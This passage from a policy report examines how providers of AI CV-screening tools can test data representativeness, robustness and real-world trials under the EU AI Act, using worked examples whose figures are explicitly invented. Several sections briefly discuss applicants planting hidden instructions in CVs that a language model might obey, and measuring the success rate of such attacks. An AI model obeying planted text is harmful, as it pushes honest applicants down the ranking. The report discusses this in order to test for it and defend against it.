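For small providers, suitable data may not exist or may cost too much. A company that has never sold its tool in Spain has no Spanish customers to supply CVs, yet it must test before its first sale. It could ask Spanish employers for old applications, but the applicants sent those CVs to get a job, and data protection law restricts their reuse for other purposes. Article 10(2) also requires the provider to address the purpose for which any personal data was originally collected. Paying volunteers for their CVs would avoid some of these problems, but volunteers may differ from real applicants.

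Labelling the CVs would cost the company roughly €57,500, on top of the price of the CVs themselves. The company needs about 2,300 CVs per market to include 460 qualified applicants, or about 6,900 for all three markets. If two experts each spend five minutes on every CV, the work takes 1,150 hours, at €50 an hour. The total is about 0.3% of the German company's turnover, but it would be 19% for a start-up with a turnover of €300,000.

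The Omnibus gave small and medium-sized companies a simpler form for their technical documentation, but did not relax the rules on representative data. This seems right, since a wrongful rejection harms an applicant just as much when the provider is small. A start-up can also begin with one country and add others as it grows.

The privacy objection is that companies should not collect such data at all. An applicant who discloses a disability for a bias test takes a risk that mainly benefits other people. Pseudonymisation protects small groups poorly, because a file on 40 Spaniards might contain only one wheelchair user from a particular town. Stronger protection can make the data less useful. The Amsterdam hospital database records ages and weights in bands to make patients harder to identify, and Tan and colleagues think the lost detail contributed to the model's weaker results there.

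Neither objection is a good reason to skip tests by country and language. In the three-market example, the company found its worst failure without any sensitive personal data, and it chose to sell in Spain. The objections are much stronger for tests by ethnicity and disability. The company may never find 460 qualified disabled warehouse workers in Poland who are willing to share their health data, however much it spends.

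For such groups, the company could start with invented CVs and then test the tool with a small number of real volunteers under the conditions of Article 4a. This would probably reveal a failure as large as the Spanish one, but not a difference of two or three percentage points. The instructions should name the groups the company could not test properly, so that employers with many applicants from those groups know to check the tool's results themselves.

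## Robustness when conditions change

Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change. The German company could test its tool on representative CVs from all three countries and still release a tool that fails on crooked scans.

### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15(1), high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The CV tool must therefore work on both its test data and the applications people send in 2031.

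Article 15(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. For example, a recruiter using a CV-screening tool might upload only half of a CV, or an employer's database might swap the day and month in every date. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If the screening tool cannot read a file, a fail-safe design would pass it to a recruiter instead of giving the applicant a low score.

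Article 15(5) covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must guard against people who tamper with training data or ready-made components, design inputs to make the model make mistakes, or try to extract confidential information.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads Article 15(4) as covering accidents and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate interference too. The label matters less than the difference in wording between the two duties. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" in 15(4) is stricter than "appropriate" in 15(5), so the company would have to do more about blurred scans than about cheats. Legislators probably did not intend that,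 but the Act does not explain how the two phrases fit together.

An applicant who hides text in a CV to get a higher score probably falls under Article 15(5). The employer invited the applicant only to send a CV, so the applicant is arguably an "unauthorised third party" when trying to manipulate the ranking.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the CV tool learned every month from the people its customers had hired. Recruiters hire mostly from the shortlist, so if the tool undervalued people returning from a long illness, few of them would be hired, and the tool could learn to undervalue them further.

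The company could look for such a loop before release by feeding the tool a year of past applications in monthly batches. After each batch, it would retrain the tool only on applicants the tool had shortlisted, then check whether wrongful rejections of people with long absences were rising.

### The missing benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of test tasks for comparing different systems. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage benchmarks, but it does not have to write any itself and has no deadline.

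There appears to be no official benchmark for high-risk systems yet, and in April 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell what form one would take. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six studies in October 2025, including one on safety benchmarks. However, MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the studies concern general-purpose models.

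The closest substitute is *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which translates the Act's principles, including the robustness and cybersecurity duties in Article 15, into technical requirements for language models. According to *VERA* (2026), COMPL-AI connects 12 of its 18 requirements to public benchmarks, and its makers at ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI state that it is not official auditing software. The German company could run these benchmarks on its language model, but it would learn little from them about how the finished tool handles a scanned Polish CV.

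Official benchmarks would also have a drawback. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that companies design systems to do well on whatever benchmark people trust, so the benchmark's flaws influence what they build. If a benchmark for hiring tools contained only neatly typed CVs, providers would have little reason to improve how their tools read photographed CVs.

### Robustness of what, and to what

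A common definition calls a model robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that this is too abstract to test, because it does not specify which changes, which outputs or how small. They distinguish "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand.

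The answer to the first question depends on which errors do the most harm. In one of their examples, a filter that selects safe videos for children should keep its precision, even if it leaves out some harmless videos. A shop's system for detecting thieves may instead need to keep its recall, even if that causes some false alarms. For the CV tool, the German company has already decided that wrongful rejections matter most, so their rate should stay low when CVs change.

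To work out which changes matter, Tamponi and colleagues look at three "drivers":

- **Use case:** the field, the task and the conditions of use. Warehouse applicants may apply by phone, so the CV tool must be able to read photographs of paper CVs.
- **Data:** their type, quantity and quality. Text can change at the level of letters (misreadings), words (an unfamiliar job title) or sentences (a different style).
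- **Model:** its design and training. A language model might obey an instruction planted in a CV. An older tool that counts keywords would ignore the instruction, but an applicant could fool it by repeating the right words.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies to show how much robustness tests can differ. Both studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images and compared AUROC before and after a change. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and used six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using a network trained on images from a Shenzhen hospital and tested on American images. A hospital would learn almost nothing from a good result in either study about the risk examined in the other.

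The CV tool can fail at several stages. Punzi and colleagues note that the first step, extracting information from the CV, is difficult because CV layouts vary so much. A poor scan can turn "2019" into "2010", and a two-column layout can attach a job title to the wrong employer. Translation can replace the name of a Polish certificate with a vague German phrase. In these cases, the scoring may work correctly but use wrong information. With planted text, the tool may read the text correctly but give it too much weight.

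### Testing changed CVs

The most direct test applies a realistic change to the test CVs and measures how much worse the tool performs. Nolte and colleagues describe robustness in this way, as the drop in accuracy between clean and changed data. Suppose the German company takes the CVs of 500 qualified applicants and records how many the tool wrongly rejects. It then makes several altered copies of each CV and runs the tool on them. These are invented results:

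| Version of the CV | Wrongly rejected (of 500) | Rate | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 15 | 3.0% | – |
| Clean scan | 17 | 3.4% | 0.4 |
| Two-column layout | 23 | 4.6% | 1.6 |
| Machine translation | 40 | 8.0% | 5.0 |
| Poor phone photograph | 60 | 12.0% | 9.0 |

The company must decide how large an increase it can tolerate. Tamponi and colleagues advise a lower tolerance where the risks are higher, but they give no figures. Since the company's limit for wrongful rejections is 5% and the tool starts at 3%, the company could defend an increase of at most 2 percentage points. That increase would lower recall from 97% to 95% and raise the number of wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The company should choose its tolerance before the test, like its other thresholds under Article 9(8).

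Clean scans pass, while translations and poor photographs clearly fail. The result for the two-column layout is under the limit, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.1% to 6.8%, so the company should test more CVs with this layout.

The tool also has to meet a minimum level of performance, as in the *Governance-as-Code* formula, because a tool could be perfectly stable across formats and still wrongly reject 40% of qualified applicants in each one.

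The totals can also hide changes to individual results. With the two-column layout, wrongful rejections rise by eight, but the tool could have newly rejected 12 people and newly accepted four. The layout would then have changed the results of 16 people whose careers were the same as before. Metamorphic testing looks for such cases by applying a change that should make no difference and checking whether each result stays the same. Nobody needs to decide which applicants are qualified, so a small company can test thousands of CVs without paying experts to label them. But this method would not detect a mistake that the tool makes on both versions of a CV.

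If the company cannot make the tool read poor photographs reliably, it can have the tool recognise them and pass them to a recruiter. Suppose this catches 50 of the 60 wrongful rejections. The remaining 10 are 2% of the 500 applicants, which is within the limit, provided the recruiter reads the CVs fairly. The company would then have to test how well the tool recognises poor photographs.

### Stress, drift and attacks

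Stress tests use extreme loads and unusual cases. The company could send the tool 5,000 applications in an hour, a 40-page academic CV, a blank page and the CV of someone who has held three jobs at once for 20 years. It should record how often the tool fails and whether the tool displays an error message when it does. A recruiter who sees an error message loses a few minutes, but without one may not notice that an applicant scored low because the tool cut off the CV after page ten.

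The company should also deliberately break parts of the system, for example by cutting the connection to the language model halfway through a batch. It can then count how many applications the tool loses or scores twice, and measure how long the tool takes to recover. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues also covers outages and changes in a third-party model's behaviour. Suitable evidence for these includes records of model versions, a fallback and monitoring for unusual results.

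To simulate drift, meaning gradual change after release, the company can build the tool on applications up to 2025 and test it on those from 2026 and 2027. It can also vary the mix of CVs. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants who write their own CVs and 7% of those who use a chatbot. If s is the share of qualified applicants who use one, the overall rate passes the 5% limit when s reaches one half:

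3% × (1 − s) + 7% × s = 5%, so s = 50%

The company could therefore set an alarm at, say, 40%. The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same, but chatbots' writing will change too. The tool would also already be failing applicants who use chatbots while the overall rate was still acceptable.

Adversarial tests begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker might know and be able to do. An applicant can change only their own CV and probably knows nothing about the tool's code, while a dishonest employee at a supplier might be able to alter the model itself. The testers then attack the tool within those limits. To test planted text, they could take the CVs of 200 unqualified applicants whom the tool rejects, add text meant to influence the score, and count how many applicants then reach the shortlist. If 30 do, the attack success rate is 15%, and each success pushes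 honest applicants down the ranking.

A filter against planted text needs its own test, because it might flag innocent people whose CV template contains invisible text. A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. If all 200 attacks in a test failed, the rule of three would suggest a true success rate below 1.5%, but that rule assumes random cases, and real attackers look for the method that works and share it with others.

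### From the law to a list of checks

Buscemi and colleagues turned the Act into a list of checks that a provider or an authority could carry out. They grouped its duties under 11 headings, seven from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines and four, such as risk management, from the Act itself. They then divided each heading into smaller requirements and matched these with methods from standards, audit manuals and research. A method is either a test, which measures how a system behaves, or a control, which checks that a procedure or safeguard exists. For Article 15 they list five tests and two controls. This report adds the examples for the CV tool.

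| Check | Type | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | A 40-page CV |
| Drift detection | Test | An alarm when the mix of CVs changes |
| Fault injection | Test | Cutting the connection to the language model |
| Backup components | Control | A second server |
| Red teaming (simulated attacks) | Test | Planted text |
| Human fallback | Control | Sending unreadable CVs to a recruiter |
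| Calibration | Test | Comparing predicted suitability with experts' assessments |

This is a useful starting list, but it contains no pass marks. Some of the tests only check whether the provider has done a test. For stress testing, for example, the assessor checks whether the system has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases. *Article 15*, from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, goes further in this direction and includes a yes-or-no check on whether robustness test reports exist. The German company could truthfully answer yes with a report showing that its tool wrongly rejects nearly one in eight qualified applicants who send a poor photograph.

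Buscemi and colleagues are trying out their list with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania, on a system that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. A hiring tool would need quite different stress tests and simulated attacks.

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out 43 requirements for robustness audits. They derived these from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records found in academic databases. They define an audit as a judgement of whether the evidence supports a specific claim about a system. One requirement is that an audit should define the claim, the parts of the system it covers, the disturbances considered and the reasons for any exclusions. For the CV tool, a claim might be that it wrongly rejects under 5% of qualified applicants whose CVs arrive as clean scans.

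The researchers then surveyed 128 practitioners and researchers with relevant experience. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support, which included agreement from at least 75% of respondents. Respondents' comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, which would cover the German company's language model.

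This is good evidence that the list makes sense to people in the field. It is not evidence that audits based on the list find more faults, because nobody has yet tried it in a real audit. Only 8.3% of the 1,720 people invited replied, and they may care more about robustness than those who did not. The database search also required words such as "practitioner" and "survey", so it could have missed purely technical studies, as the researchers acknowledge.

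### Can robustness be tested in general?

Owotogbe and colleagues argue that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to others. Tamponi and colleagues similarly argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. If they are right, a provider cannot truthfully call its tool "robust" without naming the changes it has tested. The CV tool's results support this view, since a company that had tested only clean scans would not have discovered the tool's problems with photographs.

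Some methods cover more than the exact cases tested. Formal methods can prove mathematically that a result stays the same for every change within a defined range, but they rely on restrictive assumptions and would be hard to apply to a large language model reading free text. Training on large and varied data can also make a system more robust to several kinds of change at once, though the provider still has to check which ones.

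A provider can also collect some evidence about changes it did not foresee. The German company could ask outsiders to alter the CVs in ways its engineers do not know about in advance. If the tool handled ten of these alterations well, the company would have some reason to expect it to handle an eleventh. This evidence would be weak, because the outsiders might think of changes similar to those the engineers had already considered.

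The claim is therefore mostly right about what tests can prove, but providers should not be allowed to name only the changes their systems can handle. Article 15(4) covers any errors, faults or inconsistencies that "may occur", whether or not the provider listed them. A company that sells a hiring tool for warehouse jobs and never tests it on phone photographs would have trouble explaining the omission to an authority.

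### Standards for each sector and a shared repository

Tamponi and colleagues want someone other than the provider to draw up the list of changes. They propose general standards that set common principles and terms, and more detailed standards for each field. The detailed standards would list the changes that systems in that field are likely to face, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and experiences. Benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and a repository would be easier to update than a standard.

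Gornet (2024), in *Too broad to handle*, also favours standards for particular sectors, arguing that they could be stricter. Gornet argues that standards for all kinds of AI have to stay vague because nobody can define technical requirements without knowing the context.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends requirements that apply across sectors as far as possible, with sector-specific ones added when necessary. The JRC thinks a complete catalogue of robustness techniques may be impossible, and that standards should instead set out how providers should choose suitable measures. Tamponi and colleagues reply that the JRC expects standards to be both generic and precise, which they think is hardly feasible. They also point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies calls for at least a range of technical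 options.

Cost is another objection. In its account of a 2022 Commission workshop, StandICT.eu warns that poorly aligned standards can cause uncertainty and "unbearable costs". A company that sells similar software for hiring and for university admissions might have to follow two sets of rules for reading the same scanned certificates. Drafting more standards would also take time, and the existing ones are already late.

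Sector standards would not settle every question either. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a court's judgement. A hiring standard could specify how to test a tool on poor photographs, but it could not determine whether a tool that fails on them unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants who cannot easily use a scanner.

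The repository has practical problems. Providers would have little reason to publish their failures where competitors, customers and authorities could read them, and a detailed entry on planted text could teach applicants how to cheat. Somebody would also have to keep the repository current. The OECD already runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, but Tamponi and colleagues find that it is not up to date.

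A short public list of changes to test hiring tools against, covering scans, photographs, layouts, translations and planted text, would still be worth having. It would reveal few secrets and save every small provider from compiling its own. It would also make it harder for a provider to claim that nobody could have foreseen a problem such as a crooked scan, though it would not give the German company the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

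## Trials in real-world conditions and regulatory sandboxes

All the tests so far use past applicants' CVs or altered copies of them. The German company could also try its tool on current job applicants. The Act calls this kind of temporary trial "testing in real-world conditions".

Real-world trials are optional. Under Article 9(7), a provider's tests "may include" them, so the company can meet Article 9 by testing on stored CVs alone if this gives it enough evidence. A general duty to run such trials would make little sense, because providers can test some systems thoroughly on recorded data, and others, such as software that controls a power grid, are too dangerous to try out on the public at an early stage.

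### When a trial counts as release

In a trial, real employers use a tool that has not passed a conformity assessment. This is lawful because Article 3(57) excludes real-world testing from the definitions of release, as long as the trial meets all the conditions in Article 57, on sandboxes, or Article 60, on trials outside them. A company that broke a condition could therefore be treated as having released an unassessed system. If it forgot to ask ten applicants for consent, an authority would probably just order it to correct the mistake, but a company that asked no applicants could hardly rely on the exclusion.

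The amended rules on trials have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. They are stricter than the rules on sales until 2 December 2027. Until then, the German company may sell its tool without any tests under the Act, but an Article 60 trial requires a plan, an approval and the applicants' consent. The company would run a trial anyway mainly because it wants to release the tool in January 2028 and needs its evidence by then.

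### Article 60 step by step

Suppose the company plans a trial starting in March 2027 with a warehouse operator in Zaragoza and an insurer in Kraków. *Article 60* on artificialintelligenceact.eu contains the amended conditions.

The company first writes a real-world testing plan that sets out the trial's aims and methods, the places, people and period it covers, and how the company will run and monitor it. The company submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, in each country where the trial takes place. If an authority does not answer within 30 days, the trial counts as approved there, except where national law does not allow this. The company otherwise assesses its tool alone, so the authority's review is a rare chance for an outsider to question the company's choice of contexts before release.

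The company then registers the trial in the EU database under an EU-wide identification number. A provider based outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU. Data from the trial may leave the EU only with legal safeguards, a rule that applies if the tool sends CVs to a language model on American servers.

The trial may last only as long as it needs to, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. Article 60 does not require a second approval. The company must tell the two employers everything relevant to their decision to take part, and sign an agreement with them on who is responsible for what. Both sides must provide qualified people to oversee the trial. Applicants who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection.

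The last condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. In hiring, a recruiter can easily disregard a score, but putting a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist achieves nothing once somebody else has the job. The employers would have to delay their final decisions until a person had checked the rejections, or hide the scores from recruiters.

The authorities can inspect the trial without warning. The company must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the danger, or else suspend or end the trial. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the company might have to report that its tool was rejecting women because of their maternity leave. The company also needs a procedure for quickly recalling the tool.

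Article 76 (Mishcon de Reya, *Supervision of Testing in Real World Conditions by Market Surveillance Authorities*) lets an authority suspend, end or order changes to a trial in its country if there has been a serious incident or it has other reason to think the trial breaks the rules. The authority must give its reasons and share them with authorities in other countries where the trial took place. If the Spanish authority stopped the trial in Zaragoza, it would have to tell the Polish authority why, but the Polish authority could let the trial in Kraków continue.

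After the trial, the company reports the final outcomes to both authorities, but Article 60 does not require it to publish them. The company is liable under ordinary liability law for any damage the trial causes.

### Consent and its exceptions

Article 61, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires applicants to consent freely before they take part. The company must first explain the trial's nature, aims, conditions and expected length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for the tool's recommendation to be reversed. It must also give applicants the trial's identification number, a contact and a dated copy of their consent. Applicants may refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and must not be disadvantaged for doing so. If they withdraw, they can have their personal data deleted, but withdrawing does not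 undo work the company has already done.

Recital 141 distinguishes consent to take part in the trial from consent under data protection law. The company therefore also needs a legal basis for processing the CVs, which a signature on the trial form does not automatically provide.

The Act makes two exceptions for systems used by the state. Providers of certain systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register their trials in a non-public section of the database. A law enforcement trial can also go ahead without participants' consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the trial nor its outcome may negatively affect the participants, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards.

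Suppose the police want to test software that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend. On a strict reading, they could record its scores and compare them with later events, but could not act on a score to a suspect's disadvantage. This protection is strong as written, but its enforcement depends almost entirely on the supervising authority, because suspects who do not know about the trial cannot withdraw or complain, and journalists cannot look it up.

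The exception from consent does not apply to migration authorities. An asylum authority must get applicants' consent before testing a system on them, but applicants may not feel free to refuse the office that will decide whether they can stay.

### What live applicants can show

The German company has no Spanish CVs because it has no Spanish customers. A trial under Article 60 would let it work lawfully with a Spanish employer before the first sale. CVs from the warehouse in Zaragoza would also help it show that its test data reflect the setting, as Article 10(4) requires.

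The safest design is a silent trial, in which the tool scores each application but recruiters never see the score. This would show whether the tool can handle this year's CVs in the formats applicants send and at the rate they arrive. To learn how recruiters react to the scores, however, the company would have to let the tool influence real decisions.

Testing with live applicants can also help the company find out who was qualified. Stored records contain interview results only for people a recruiter chose to interview, so nobody knows how many of the others were qualified. In a trial, the employer can interview a random sample of the people the tool would have rejected.

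Suppose 1,000 people take part. The tool would shortlist 250 of them, and interviews show that 194 of these are qualified. The employer also interviews 100 of the other 750, chosen at random, and finds two qualified people. Scaled up, that suggests about 15 qualified people among the 750:

15 ÷ (194 + 15) ≈ 7.2%

The estimated rate of wrongful rejections is over the company's 5% limit, but the estimate is based on only two people. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 in 100 runs from about 0.5% to 7%, which corresponds to 4 to 53 missed applicants and a wrongful rejection rate of 2% to 21%. The company would need several hundred more interviews to determine whether the rate exceeds the limit, and few employers would agree to interview that many people they don't expect to hire.

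The time limit is also a problem. A trial from March to August would miss the warehouse's Christmas recruitment, when the mix of applicants may be quite different. Even a full year is too short to learn how most of the new employees turn out.

### How consent can skew the sample

People who agree to a trial may differ from those who refuse. For example, an applicant with a long career gap after an illness has more reason than most to distrust a tool that scores CVs. In a hypothetical case, the tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants with unbroken careers and 15% of those with long gaps, who are also less likely to consent to the trial.

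| | All qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected if all took part | Applicants who consent | Wrongly rejected in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken career | 800 | 24 | 600 | 18 |
| Long gap | 200 | 30 | 80 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 54 (5.4%) | 680 | 30 (4.4%) |

The tool meets the 5% limit in the trial but not among all applicants. Each trial result is correct, but the group for which the tool works badly makes up too little of the sample.

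If the company knows that people with long gaps make up 20% of qualified applicants, it can correct the total by weighting each group's result by its real share:

0.80 × 3% + 0.20 × 15% = 5.4%

This works only for differences that the company has thought of and can measure. It also assumes that the 80 people who consented resemble the 120 who did not. If the people with the longest gaps were the most likely to refuse, 15% would be too low, and no weighting could reveal it. The company cannot check by running the tool on the people who refused.

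Withdrawals could skew the results further, since people who have just been rejected for a job are probably the most likely to demand that the company delete their data. The company should count errors throughout the trial so that a later deletion doesn't remove a wrongful rejection from the total.

A very high consent rate could also indicate a problem, because people who badly need work may sign for fear that refusing will count against them. Their participation would make the sample more representative, but their consent would not be free. The employer could reduce the pressure by asking through a third party and not telling recruiters who had refused.

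Refusals also make trials longer. If 68% of applicants consent, as in the example, the Spanish employer must receive around 3,400 applications to supply the 2,300 CVs the company needs per market. Many employers would not get that many in six months. For most small providers, a trial can therefore only supplement tests on stored CVs. A trial can reveal large failures and surprises, but is unlikely to prove by itself that a tool meets a strict threshold.

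### Trials of medical devices, cars and robots

The 2024 Act allowed Article 60 trials only for Annex III systems. The Omnibus extended them to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Other laws on trials of these products still apply, so a hospital that tests diagnostic software may also have to follow the rules on clinical studies.

The Omnibus added Article 60a for Section B products, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. Under this article, trials are allowed only in member states that choose to permit them. Those states must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before using it. A robot maker can therefore apply for a trial only in countries that have adopted a framework, while a medical device maker can apply in any EU country.

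These trials are meant to check whether a system meets Articles 8 to 15, even though none of those articles applies directly to Section B products. The frameworks must include many of the conditions in Article 60(4), but not all:

| Condition in Article 60(4) | Does it apply under Article 60a? |
|---|---|
| (a) Submitting a plan to the authority | Replaced: provider and authority must agree on a plan |
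| (b) Approval, in some cases by silence | Replaced by the same agreement |
| (c) Registration in the EU database | No |
| (d) to (j) EU representative, data transfers, time limit, vulnerable people, agreement with deployers, consent, oversight | Yes |
| (k) Outputs that people can reverse and disregard | No |

Replacing points (a) and (b) probably makes the rules stricter, because an authority that does not answer has not given its agreement. Without point (c), it is harder for the public to find out that a trial is taking place on local roads.

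The most important omission is point (k), which requires that people can both reverse and disregard an AI system's outputs. The legislators may have dropped it for a practical reason. When an AI system brakes a car at 100 km/h, nobody can reverse the braking afterwards, so a strict reading of point (k) would rule out many of the trials that Article 60a is supposed to allow. But the legislators could have kept the requirement that people can disregard the outputs, since a test driver who can override the brakes meets it. The Omnibus recitals on real-world testing do not explain why they dropped both requirements.

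As a result, Article 60a does not expressly require anyone to be able to override a system during a trial on a public road. Other rules partly fill this gap. Qualified people must oversee the trial effectively, the framework must ensure a high level of protection, and vehicle law still applies except where it would prevent the trial. Member states can also require an override in their frameworks, and should do so wherever a person could react in time.

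In real-world trials, consent protects only subjects, whom the Act defines as people who participate in the testing. This includes a passenger who signs up for a ride in a test car, but probably not a cyclist whom the car overtakes.

The Omnibus also neglected to update Article 3(57), so the definition of real-world testing still refers only to Articles 57 and 60. Read literally, the definition does not stop an Article 60a trial from counting as release. This is unlikely to matter much, because the Act's main duties do not apply directly to Section B products.

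### How a sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment where a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time before release, under an authority's supervision. The British financial regulator opened the first one in 2016 and modelled it on clinical trials, as Ahern recounts in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Financial sandboxes have since spread to about 70% of EU countries.

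The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that covers the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The plan may include a trial on real people. Since the Omnibus, a plan that does so must incorporate the real-world testing plan, so that the provider does not need two documents. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the provider did and learned.

Article 60's heading limits it to trials outside sandboxes, but Article 76 requires authorities to check trials inside them against its conditions too. Authorities may waive only the time limit and the protection of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Letting a supervised trial run longer makes sense, but it is much harder to see why a supervised trial should need less protection for children, and the Act does not explain this.

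Sandbox participants must still comply with the law, but under Article 57(12), authorities do not fine a provider that keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. This protection is limited because most of the Act's duties start only at release. It may matter more for fines under data protection law, which it covers if the data protection authority has taken part and given advice. Article 59 also lets some sandbox projects reuse personal data that others collected for a different purpose, but only in areas of public interest such as health, transport and public services. A private hiring tool would not qualify, so the German company could not use the sandbox to obtain old Spanish job applications.

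Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Member states may run one jointly. The AI Office may also open a sandbox at EU level, but only for systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The German company uses another company's model, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

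The Commission adopted the detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. Its recitals, as given in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), explain how authorities should run them. Small and medium-sized companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while others may have to cover the actual costs. Authorities choose participants partly by how novel the system is and how much others could learn from the project. A CV-ranking tool is hardly new in 2026, but better safeguards for fundamental rights can also count as novel. The German company could offer to develop a method for testing foreign vocational certificates, which every maker of hiring software could use.

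Section B products, such as cars, can enter a sandbox only once their sector's law includes the AI Act's requirements, but Article 60a already lets member states allow trials outside a sandbox. A carmaker may therefore be able to test on public roads before it can get an authority's advice in a sandbox.

### What Spain's pilot has produced

Spain began its sandbox pilot in 2022, before the Act existed. In August 2025 it was still the only member state with an operating sandbox, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Five others were setting one up and 16 had announced no plans. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports that the Spanish sandbox has hosted 12 systems, all high-risk.

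The pilot's most useful product so far is probably the set of guides that the Spanish agency AESIA published in December 2025, which includes the advice on metrics and model cards discussed earlier. Companies that never entered the sandbox can use these guides, which partly answers the complaint that sandboxes help only the few companies selected for them.

Twelve systems are too few to show whether sandboxes make AI safer, and the number of participants does not show how many faults the tests found. Evidence from finance is also of limited help. Ahern cites studies that link sandboxes to more investment in financial start-ups, but investors may like a product that has been through a sandbox even if it is no better for customers. Ahern also reports mixed findings on competition and little research on whether sandboxes work.

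### Will authorities cope, and will providers come?

The Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities will have more resources than others, and that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. Ahern similarly warns that countries may interpret the Act differently. The November regulation should help, because it sets common selection criteria and aims for mutual recognition of results. But it came less than nine months before the deadline, and common procedures do not give the less-resourced authorities more engineers.

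Understaffing is a greater danger outside sandboxes because of the 30-day rule. In countries that allow approval by silence, a trial is approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, so an authority with too few staff can approve trials without reading the plans. The rule is fair in aiming to protect small companies from waiting indefinitely, but it should exclude trials that affect access to a job, a school or a benefit.

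It is also doubtful whether providers will want to take part in sandboxes. Ahern identifies three drawbacks: companies worry about confidentiality, the authority cannot relax the law for them, and completing a sandbox successfully does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. To compensate, the Act requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take exit reports positively into account and speed up the assessment. This is of some use to a maker of biometric systems, but the German company assesses its own tool and so has no outside assessment to speed up. A good exit report could still help the company if an authority later questioned the tool.

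*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, argues that sandboxes provide legal certainty and help authorities learn. While official benchmarks are missing, free advice on what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy would be valuable to a company with sixty employees, but less so to a larger firm with its own lawyers.

On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, not only those for AI (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for these non-binding principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The sandboxes they cover can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements. If companies come to expect exemptions, the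 AI Act's sandboxes may look even less attractive.

### The risk to test subjects

The most serious objection to trials is that they expose people to a system nobody has yet shown to be safe. Consent does not fully answer this objection, because applicants cannot judge from a short form how likely the tool is to be wrong about them.

But if the company skips the trial, the tool will first assess live applicants after release. They will not have agreed to a test, and nobody will be interviewing a sample of the people it rejects. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified Spaniards, as in the three-market example, and the company's first Spanish customers receive applications from 2,000 qualified people a year. If recruiters follow the tool, 600 qualified applicants a year will lose their chance of a job. A silent trial with a few dozen qualified applicants could reveal the problem without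 any of them losing an interview.

This is a strong argument for silent trials, and a weaker one for trials in which the scores affect who gets hired. The company should start with stored CVs, fix any problems it finds, and then run the tool silently in Zaragoza and Kraków. It should show recruiters the scores only if the tool meets its thresholds in both cities.

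## Human users and fundamental rights

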